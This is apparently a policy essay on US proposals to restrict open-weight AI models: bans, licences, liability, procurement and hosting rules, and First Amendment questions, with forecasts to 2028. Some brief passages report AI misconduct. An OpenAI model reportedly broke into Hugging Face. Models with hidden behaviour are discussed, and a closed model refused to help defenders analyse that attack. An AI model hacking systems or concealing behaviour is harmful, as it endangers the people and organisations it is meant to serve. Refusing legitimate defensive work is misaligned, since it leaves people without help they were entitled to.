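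Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, doubted this because Fable 5 had been available for only a short time and had been offline for part of it. A month earlier, Anthropic had told a Senate committee that Alibaba, another Chinese company, had carried out the largest distillation campaign it had detected so far. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the practice theft and said the government could impose sanctions. Some Republicans had wanted sanctions since the spring. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Bill Huizenga that would have officials identify the companies responsible and consider sanctions or blacklisting.

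Press reports that month mentioned several other options. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* lists trade blacklists, security warnings and an executive order aimed at open models themselves. A CNBC report, reposted on Slashdot, also mentioned a ban on government purchases that could extend to private companies serving the government. Sanctions for copying would have punished particular firms, but an order on open models could have affected anyone who published weights.

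### The Nvidia letter

On 24 July Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) with 24 other organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. The letter asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power. It also asked them not to treat ordinary distillation as theft, because developers commonly use it to improve and test models, and suggested dealing with unlawful copying through narrower laws and contracts.

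OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three leading American developers, were not among the original signatories. According to Masnick, news coverage quickly focused on their absence, and OpenAI and Google signed a few days later. The copy that Microsoft hosts has a longer list of signatories, including Amazon, SpaceX and the food delivery company DoorDash. At the time, two House committees were investigating DoorDash's use of Chinese models.

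Most signatories are businesses that build on AI models or sell to those that do. Nvidia profits when more companies run models on its chips, whoever made the models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Nvidia had also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, another of the original 25 signatories. The longer list includes EleutherAI, WordPress.org and a few other communities, but not the Apache, Python or Eclipse foundations, which had worked hard on the Cyber Resilience Act.

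### Anthropic's separate position

Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered in a statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". According to SiliconANGLE, he instead wanted controls on the export of advanced chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed.

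In his headline, Masnick accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. He pointed out that the company had never released an open-weight model and had trained its own models on a library of pirated books. He also thought that if Americans could not use the best open models, the rest of the world would build the next generation of software on Chinese ones, much as the internet came to run on Linux.

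Powerful models may need testing even if the charge of hypocrisy is fair. A stronger objection is that the same tests would affect open and closed models differently. Suppose a model can help someone make a biological weapon unless its safeguards stop it. It may pass if the company runs it on its own servers and can keep the safeguards in place, but fail if the company publishes the weights, because the company must then assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. Amodei would presumably reply that the risks really do differ, and he would be right, but for the most capable models his rule could have the same effect as a ban on publishing weights.

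### What the administration did next

The administration did not impose a ban. Zhou reported on 15 October that it had neither blacklisted the Chinese developers over distillation nor issued a comprehensive new policy on the practice, and there is no sign that it had done either by early December. It may have adopted the mildest of the July options, security warnings, since the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency published a joint advisory in September that the House committees later drew on.

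Anthropic meanwhile made distillation harder. In October it said it had stopped customers from editing past conversations to extract a model's reasoning and had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It estimated its measures had cut how much reasoning people could extract by 90 to 99%. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, suggested that such defences made government action less urgent.

The letter may have helped prevent an executive order, but it is hard to say how much. The administration had shelved the blacklist months before K3 appeared, for diplomatic reasons that still applied in July. It had also endorsed open models a year earlier, so the signatories were asking it to keep its existing policy.

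### The case for restriction

The fullest official argument for restrictions came on 20 November from Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China. They had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models and had received briefings from DoorDash, Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used the models for customer service, programming and inventory.

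The most alarming part of the chairs' report concerns hacking. In September an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks by itself, about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST, the government's standards institute, called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks to date. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, anyone can strip out the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committee also cites a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

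Özcan and colleagues had made a more general version of this argument in 2025. They noted that harmless-looking fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, and that standard tests often miss the change. Licences do not help much either. Meta's forbade military use, yet Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for military purposes. Nobody had yet caused a catastrophe with open weights, but Özcan and colleagues thought waiting for one would be a serious mistake, since the model would already be widely distributed by then. They proposed that developers open their models in stages and release the weights only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable.

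The House chairs also worry about dependence. They compare Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. Chinese developers run at heavy losses with state support, and some have begun to require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. Beijing has reportedly considered keeping its most advanced models at home. The chairs add that a Chinese model may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests do not detect, and that buyers may not know a product contains one after people have modified and renamed it.

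The comparison with Huawei is imperfect because carriers relied on Huawei for repairs and updates, while a company that has downloaded a model can run it for years without contacting its maker, even on a computer with no internet connection. Beijing could withhold the next version, which would hurt a company that needs the latest model, but it could not switch off copies already downloaded. The worry about hidden behaviour is harder to answer, because nobody can check for it by reading the weights.

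### The case against restriction

The letter of 24 July accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace, but argues that a ban is the wrong response. Attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability to find flaws and practise against attacks. Closed models also carry risks, since thieves can steal them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. If a few companies control all the best models, one failure could affect everybody.

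Much of the letter is about money and control. A business with open weights can choose a small, cheap model for routine work, keep its data on its own computers and change suppliers without losing what it has built. The Open Source Initiative expects start-ups to bear most of the cost of restrictions, because they would have to buy access from their competitors. It also points out that foreigners would keep studying and improving the forbidden models, while American security researchers would find it harder to examine them.

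Some of this is persuasive only for older models. The Open Source Initiative relies on research it had cited to the White House in 2025, which found no evidence that people could misuse open models more easily than closed ones. That research predates Zhipu's model matching one that Anthropic had withheld. The letter's comparison with open-source software is also incomplete. When volunteers fix a security flaw in a program, users become safer by installing the new version, but a criminal has no reason to replace a dangerous model with a safer one.

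The claim that a national ban would leave the models available elsewhere is much stronger, and it exposes a mismatch in the chairs' argument. Barring American companies from using DeepSeek would not have affected the people who attacked the Korean banks. Such a ban on Chinese models may reduce American firms' dependence on them and exposure to hidden flaws, but it does almost nothing about foreign hackers. To stop them, a government would have to prevent a dangerous model's release anywhere in the world or help potential victims repair their systems first.

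The chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, sharing more information about threats, and building American open models that can compete on price. They agree with Nvidia on the last point. They do not ask for a general ban. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that the investigation also examined whether American firms had any choice between expensive closed models at home and cheap Chinese ones. A bill before Congress in September would also promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

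### What the procurement bans would cover

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced H.R. 10670, the China FIREWALL Act, on 1 October 2026. As Zhou describes it, the bill would stop federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", make them remove any they already have, and bar them from buying other companies' software that relies on such models. It has exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research, so government experts could still examine the models.

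Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would order the Defense Department to prohibit models from ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba. The ban would also cover "derivative models" whose weights or training data come substantially from a prohibited model. The section's examples are fine-tuning, distillation, merging two models, and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely so that they fit on a smaller computer).

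These restrictions could reach American products such as Cursor, whose maker, Anysphere, built one of its models, Composer 2, from an earlier Kimi model. Composer 2 would probably count as a derivative, so the Defense Department could not use it even though an American company sells it. Under H.R. 10670, civilian agencies could not buy products that depended on it either. Anysphere could still sell Composer 2 to everyone else, but it might decide that maintaining two versions is too much trouble, as software companies did with encryption in the 1990s.

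The same list describes much of what volunteers do with open models. Hobbyists publish thousands of quantised and fine-tuned versions, often within days of a release. Neither measure would forbid or punish this. But a defence contractor would need to know which models each version was derived from, and an informal project may have no record of that. The contractor could avoid having to check by refusing all models from volunteers.

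Neither measure had become law by mid-October. Section 1651 has the better vehicle, since Congress passes a defence act every year.

### What the safety bills would mean for published weights

Other bills would regulate powerful models wherever they come from. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill's contents had appeared in a discussion draft only seven weeks earlier. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later "substantial modification". The summary mentions no exemption for open weights.

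Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on its abilities and risks before releasing it. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety plan and an annual audit. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, they would have to give an independent verifier continuous access to their work. Few volunteers could reach even the lowest threshold by training their own model. Someone who modified an open frontier model might reach it, depending on how a new Commerce Department official defined "substantial" modification.

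The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on preliminary evidence and for renewable 90-day periods after a full finding. Such an order would work well against a closed service, but for open weights it would have to come before release. An order issued later could stop the developer from deploying the model, but the summary describes no power over people who already have copies or sites that host them.

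The bill's definition of catastrophic risk could favor open developers, because it counts help with a biological or cyber weapon only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". Once somebody has published a dangerous model, a second developer could argue that its model adds nothing new. The NTIA's similar test of added risk has the same weakness, because each release makes the next one easier to justify.

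Another bill from the same week, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require leading developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The OpenAI incident also led Representative Suhas Subramanyam to try to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A shutdown requirement, taken literally, would prevent companies from publishing the weights of any model it covered. Wiener faced the same problem in California and solved it by exempting copies that the developer no longer controlled, but this also removed the protection where it was most needed.

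In September senators from both parties were drafting a bill to let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would cover only the most advanced models, and that Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that had them. If the final text keeps that scope, the bill would not apply to most current American open models.

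Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It combines safety plans and incident reports with emergency powers over dangerous models, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on the same subjects, while the SAFE AI Act would let them go further. A small open project might find one national rule easier to follow than fifty state ones. The sponsors are still asking for advice on the wording, so developers can raise the question of published weights before there is a bill.

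### Who speaks for volunteers

Companies have done most of the visible lobbying in 2026. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, which also took part in the patent and SOPA disputes, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The alliance emphasised lower costs across many industries.

That argument helps volunteers when the proposal is a ban, but it helps them less when legislators turn to details. A large company can document where its models came from, pay an auditor and keep a separate version for the government, but a student who merges two models at home can't do any of these things. In 2024 EleutherAI helped make the case for such people, and Wiener's $10 million threshold protected them. The Nvidia letter contains no request for comparable protection. The Open Source Initiative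 comes closer, since it wants governments to fund evaluation, open datasets and maintainers of shared software. But it too argues mainly from the needs of start-ups, and it doesn't say how a derivative-model rule should treat someone who has no business.

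## What the earlier cases predict for limits on open weights

Open weights have much in common with the encryption programs of the 1990s. Anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and Hugging Face offered more than 200,000 text-generation models by 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. Foreign developers make good ones, just as hundreds of foreign companies were making encryption by 1999. Large American firms also depend on them. For example, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

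Ease of copying predicts little by itself, because DeCSS spread just as easily and the ban on it survived. The interests of large firms are a better guide, since by the end large companies opposed every measure that developers defeated. But those interests have changed. In the 1990s American firms wanted to sell encryption, and the controls lost them customers abroad. Airbnb is a buyer, and the American firms that sell closed models would gain if its cheapest suppliers disappeared. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. OpenAI later signed the letter in favour of open weights, so the industry is not split cleanly between open and closed developers, but it is less united than the software companies were over encryption.

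### How weights differ from earlier code

The cost of training makes limits on open weights more likely to work. Philip Zimmermann could write PGP without a large company behind him, but only a few companies can afford to train a leading model. A government can identify the ones in its own country and deal with them before they publish anything, though they can also afford lobbyists to oppose restrictions. If these companies withhold their new models, volunteers can keep modifying old ones but cannot train successors, so access could shrink without any new law. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (quoted by Nobel and colleagues).

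Limits on the largest models are also easier to enforce because of the hardware those models need. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. At half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of about 44 top gaming graphics cards. Most businesses would rent that much computing from a cloud company or pay one to run the model for them. A government can regulate those cloud companies, but it has no similar way to control a small model that runs on a laptop.

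Like PGP, a published model can't be recalled, but it can also become more dangerous later if somebody removes its safeguards. Officials therefore have a strong reason to act before release, which makes licences more attractive to them. They are less likely to restrict models that are already out, because the release can't be undone. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, published in July, downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

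Officials also describe graver harms than they did in the 1990s, including attacks on banks and help with biological weapons. This makes restriction more likely, but outsiders can check these claims more easily than they could check the NSA's. A week after Kimi K3 appeared, British and American government institutes published a joint test of its hacking ability. They found it significantly weaker than other leading models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Two months later, tests suggested the opposite about Zhipu's newest model. If officials keep publishing such results, fear of hacking should lead to limits mainly on the models that tests show are good at it.

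The Chinese origin of so many open models may matter most. Legislators can vote against DeepSeek without seeming to vote against openness, even though Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The models' origin also undermines an argument that worked in the 1990s, when officials came to accept that foreigners would use encryption anyway and had better use American products. Congress already fears that Americans will use Chinese models, so a lobbyist who warns that they will do so anyway reinforces that fear.

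However, the White House is also cautious because the models come from China. It held back the wider blacklist to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a milder plan to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes the plan as a way to discourage use of these models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The models' Chinese origin therefore makes limits on American buyers and hosts much more likely, but has less effect on the chance of a general ban.

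### Are weights speech?

American courts began to protect source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. Nobody writes weights by hand, and nobody can read them. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) therefore argues that weights are mainly instructions to a machine and that the First Amendment does not generally protect their distribution. Even the withdrawn opinion in Bernstein's favour covered only source code and expressly excluded object code, the ones and zeros that a compiler produces for the computer.

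In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit called source code an expressive way to exchange information about programming. Rozenshtein answers with an example from another legal scholar, Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make padlocks speech. If it did, nearly everything would be speech, since everything conveys information about itself.

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion for models trained on language. Paradis separates an AI system's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. The weights represent a huge collection of human writing, and people decide what goes into it and how much each part counts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a selection of other people's speech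 is expressive. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. Paradis also rejects the objection that weights are unreadable, because the First Amendment protects the music on a CD even though nobody can read the marks on the disc.

The comparison to a CD is a good reply to the claim that an unreadable file cannot be speech. It is less helpful for deciding whether weights are speech, because a CD player always plays what the musicians recorded, whereas a model's output depends on what its user asks for. Paradis accepts that a model is not a faithful copy of its training data but finds no rule in existing cases that makes this difference matter. The argument about selection is also much stronger for a model with a deliberate point of view than for one whose developers trained it to find flaws in software.

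Users may have a stronger First Amendment claim than developers. Rozenshtein concedes that a ban on weights could violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as the government could not justify banning a video game on the grounds that its code is unreadable. He thinks this claim would rarely help, because most people use closed models or reach a model through a cloud service. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that the text a model produces is protected, and criticises a judge who doubted that "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) are speech. If appeals courts accept that argument, a researcher who needs to run a model privately would have a better case than its publisher.

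A court's answer determines how hard the government must work to defend a rule:

- If weights are not speech, the government needs only a rational reason, and it nearly always wins.
- If weights are partly speech but the rule targets what they do, the court applies intermediate scrutiny, the test that upheld the DMCA in *Corley*. The government must show a substantial interest and must not burden much more speech than necessary.
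- If the rule targets ideas, or if weights are "pure speech", as Paradis argues, the court applies strict scrutiny. The government then needs a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule.

Courts seem most likely to apply intermediate scrutiny, at perhaps 60%, because judges have usually applied it when they accepted that a program was speech. Otherwise, they would most likely hold that weights are not speech at all. Under intermediate scrutiny, a limit on models that fail a test for hacking or biological weapons would probably survive. Courts would be more likely to strike down a ban on every model above a certain size, since many large models may be harmless.

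The Supreme Court used the same test in January 2025 to uphold the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court relied mainly on the data TikTok collected about Americans. That reason does not fit downloaded weights well, since they can run without sending anything to China.

The government could also weaken its own case by giving the wrong reason for a restriction. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, proposes standards that would measure several properties of a model, including its "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". The results could then justify restrictions. A judge would probably treat a rule against hidden back doors as regulating function. But a rule that excluded a model for denying the Tiananmen Square massacre would target an opinion and invite strict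 scrutiny, even though the opinion is false.

Licences carry a separate legal risk. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet they still classify restrictions on open release as a prior restraint. Judge Patel objected to the encryption licences partly because officials had no deadline and applicants could not go to court. A modern licensing law could avoid those objections by setting a deadline and letting applicants go to court.

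### A ban on publication

Thirteen earlier cases are too few to calculate odds from, so the percentages here and below are judgements. They concern the United States up to the end of 2028.

The closest precedent for a general ban on publishing weights is the old encryption rule, under which programmers needed a licence to put source code online. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, the Business Software Alliance and most universities would oppose a ban, and Anthropic has said it does not want one. Exempting open developers, the usual compromise, would defeat the purpose of a ban, so Congress would have to reject the proposal or pass it over the objections of much of the industry. The chance that a general ban takes effect is about 5%.

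The most likely exception to this forecast is an emergency order after a serious attack. According to *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, officials have already suggested using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to restrict business dealings that involve Chinese models. In 2020 federal judges blocked an order against TikTok partly because that act protects trade in "informational materials", and nobody knows whether model weights would count as such materials. The forecast would look doubtful if a congressional committee approved a ban that applied regardless of what a model can do, or if Nvidia and Microsoft stopped objecting, and it would be proved wrong if a ban took effect.

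### A licence before release

A licence is more likely, because the government has already required something similar for closed models. In June it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Kerry 2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*). Anthropic had to stop for two weeks and then received limited permission to release Mythos 5 (Kitson 2026, *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*). The encryption licences are the closest precedent for published weights, but the order to Anthropic shows that officials can now act quickly under existing law.

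President Trump also signed an executive order on 3 June that called for a system of testing before release. Companies may choose to submit closed models for review. Axios reported that the framework expressly exempts open models once their developers have released them. However, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told AI companies on 4 August that the administration was considering extending the framework to open weights.

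Nvidia, Meta and smaller developers of open models would probably resist a compulsory test. Anthropic supports one, and OpenAI and Google could afford it, so this dispute would look more like the divided fight over upload filters than the campaign against SOPA. Legislators could easily exempt volunteers by setting a high threshold for size or spending. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Legislators would find it much harder to exempt powerful open models, because they could not stop those models after release.

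There is about a 40% chance that, by the end of 2028, federal law will require the most capable models, including open ones, to pass a test before release. If Congress passes such a law, there is about a 90% chance that it will exempt hobbyists and university laboratories. The reasoning behind both forecasts would be wrong if Congress made tests compulsory but exempted all open weights, because legislators would then have given up their main aim in order to satisfy developers.

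The wording would matter a great deal to open developers, because a company can pass a single test before publishing but cannot promise to monitor every copy for years.

Chinese developers might never apply for approval. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests allowing a model on the American market only if it passes review, and points out that China already makes developers submit models for approval before offering them to the public. A foreign model that failed would still be available to download, so regulators would have to enforce the rule through the companies that host or sell it.

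### Liability for other people's changes

A liability law could make the original developer pay when somebody modifies a published model and causes harm. The closest successful precedent, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, instead places most duties on the company that sells a finished product. California's SB 1047 would have made developers partly responsible for modified versions, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Slater's principle that duties should follow knowledge and control is a strong argument against blaming a developer for a stranger's changes. The argument is weaker when the developer knew that anyone could cheaply remove the safeguards and published anyway.

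Meta, Nvidia, investors and universities would fight any law that made developers broadly responsible for outsiders' modified versions of their models. There is about an 80% chance that no such state or federal statute will pass. This prediction would be wrong if a statute passed without an equivalent of Wiener's $10 million threshold, which ended the original developer's responsibility for heavily modified models.

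Courts might create the liability without a new statute. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, including one from a Florida pastor who blames a blood clot in his lung on ChatGPT's medical advice. Such cases concern services that companies run themselves. A developer who published weights could argue that the person who removed the safeguards caused the harm, and would have a good chance of winning. But a volunteer might stop publishing after the first letter from a lawyer, as some researchers did under the DMCA. If an appeals court ruled against a developer over somebody else's modified version, the decision would have a far greater effect than most of the bills now before Congress.

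### Government purchases

Bans on government purchases are the easiest to predict because some already exist. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an order, dated 24 July, that requires federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026). Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) notes that the department did not specify the security threats behind the order.

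The closest precedents are the restrictions on Huawei's network equipment and on drones from the Chinese company DJI. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal agencies, police departments and power companies widely used DJI's drones before the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025. The main opponents of a wider ban on Chinese AI would be software companies that build on Chinese models, and they would have to ask Congress to let the government keep buying Chinese technology. Because a purchase ban leaves researchers and hobbyists free to publish, most developers have little reason to fight it, and a constitutional challenge would be weak.

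There is about a 90% chance that the federal government will extend its bans to at least one more Chinese developer by the end of 2028 and keep them in place. A deal with Beijing that reversed the DeepSeek order would be the clearest sign that this forecast was wrong. The ban on products derived from Chinese models is less likely to last, because contractors may persuade officials that they cannot trace every model's origin.

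These rules can affect people who never sell to the government. The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that experts think the order may influence which models software firms and cloud providers choose. A cloud company that serves both federal agencies and private customers may find it simpler to drop a banned model for everyone.

### Duties on hosts

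Hugging Face hosts models for people to download, while cloud companies also run them for paying customers. The closest precedent for a duty on download sites is Article 17 of the EU's copyright directive. The EU exempted GitHub from it because filtering code would have done little for musicians. For cloud companies, a better precedent is the Commerce Department's power to restrict foreign information technology. The department used it in June 2024 to ban the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, and in January 2025 to restrict Chinese technology in cars that connect to the internet. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* explains that the department could use the same power to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese services.

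Officials came close to a hosting rule in 2025. According to Axios, the White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. No sensible company would give such a guarantee, so the order would have effectively banned hosting those models. Officials who feared that regulation would harm innovation blocked it, along with draft supply-chain rules from the Commerce Department. Some of those officials have since left the government.

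Hugging Face and the businesses that use Chinese models would oppose a hosting ban. Microsoft, Amazon and Google might not fight it as hard as they fought SOPA or the rules on hacking tools, because each sells access to American models that compete with the Chinese ones. The chance of a federal ban on hosting some Chinese models by the end of 2028 is about 30%, and a ban that took effect would probably survive in court. A requirement that hosts check every uploaded model is less likely, at about 10%, because it would burden harmless projects and add little. The forecast would be wrong if the Commerce Department used its supply-chain power against Moonshot or Alibaba, and a published draft would be an early warning of that.

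### A hosting ban, step by step

Suppose the Commerce Department forbids American companies to host any AI model that has not passed a government test. A retailer in Ohio uses a large Chinese model to answer customers' questions, and pays an American cloud company to run it. The model has not passed the test, so the cloud company switches it off the day the ban starts. The retailer has broken no rule and can still legally own a copy of the weights.

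The retailer can move to an approved model, but its staff must rewrite and retest the software that uses it, which the House chairs say can take months. It could buy its own machines, although a model the size of Kimi K3 needs far more memory than an ordinary office server has. Renting machines from the cloud company would work only if the ban did not count that as hosting. A French cloud company could offer the same model, unless the ban also stopped Americans from using foreign hosts. A bank could probably afford to run the model itself, but a small shop would usually switch to an approved model.

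A hobbyist running a smaller Chinese model on a laptop would notice little at first. The next download could be harder, depending on whether "hosting" includes storing a file. If it does, Hugging Face would have to remove the model's page, and people would turn to foreign sites or BitTorrent. If not, the file would stay on Hugging Face, an American site that could not legally run the model for customers.

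If nine in ten of the model's American business users relied on hosts to run it, the ban could stop up to 90% of that use without deleting any copies. A criminal abroad could still use an existing copy or get another one.

The ban might also hurt some people who defend against hackers. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July, the company asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack, but the model refused because the request looked like hacking. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open model from Zhipu, on its own machines, according to *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. A hosting ban could allow such internal use, but somebody would have to request that exception before the rule took effect.

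In this example, developers would have kept the legal right to publish weights, but most businesses would have lost practical access to the model. Something similar happened with Wi-Fi routers. The FCC agreed that third-party firmware was allowed, but manufacturers could still lock it out. Businesses could lose practical access to open models even without a ban. One person familiar with the government's discussions told Axios that the pressure on Chinese models was "slower and more durable", citing purchasing rules, blacklist threats and public campaigns aimed at the companies that use them.

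Access also depends on private decisions that a campaign in Washington can't easily change. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Microsoft states in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, including open Chinese ones, and leaves safety checks to the customer. A cautious business may therefore choose a different model. Moonshot requires any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially. A large American host would still need Moonshot's consent even if every proposed restriction failed.
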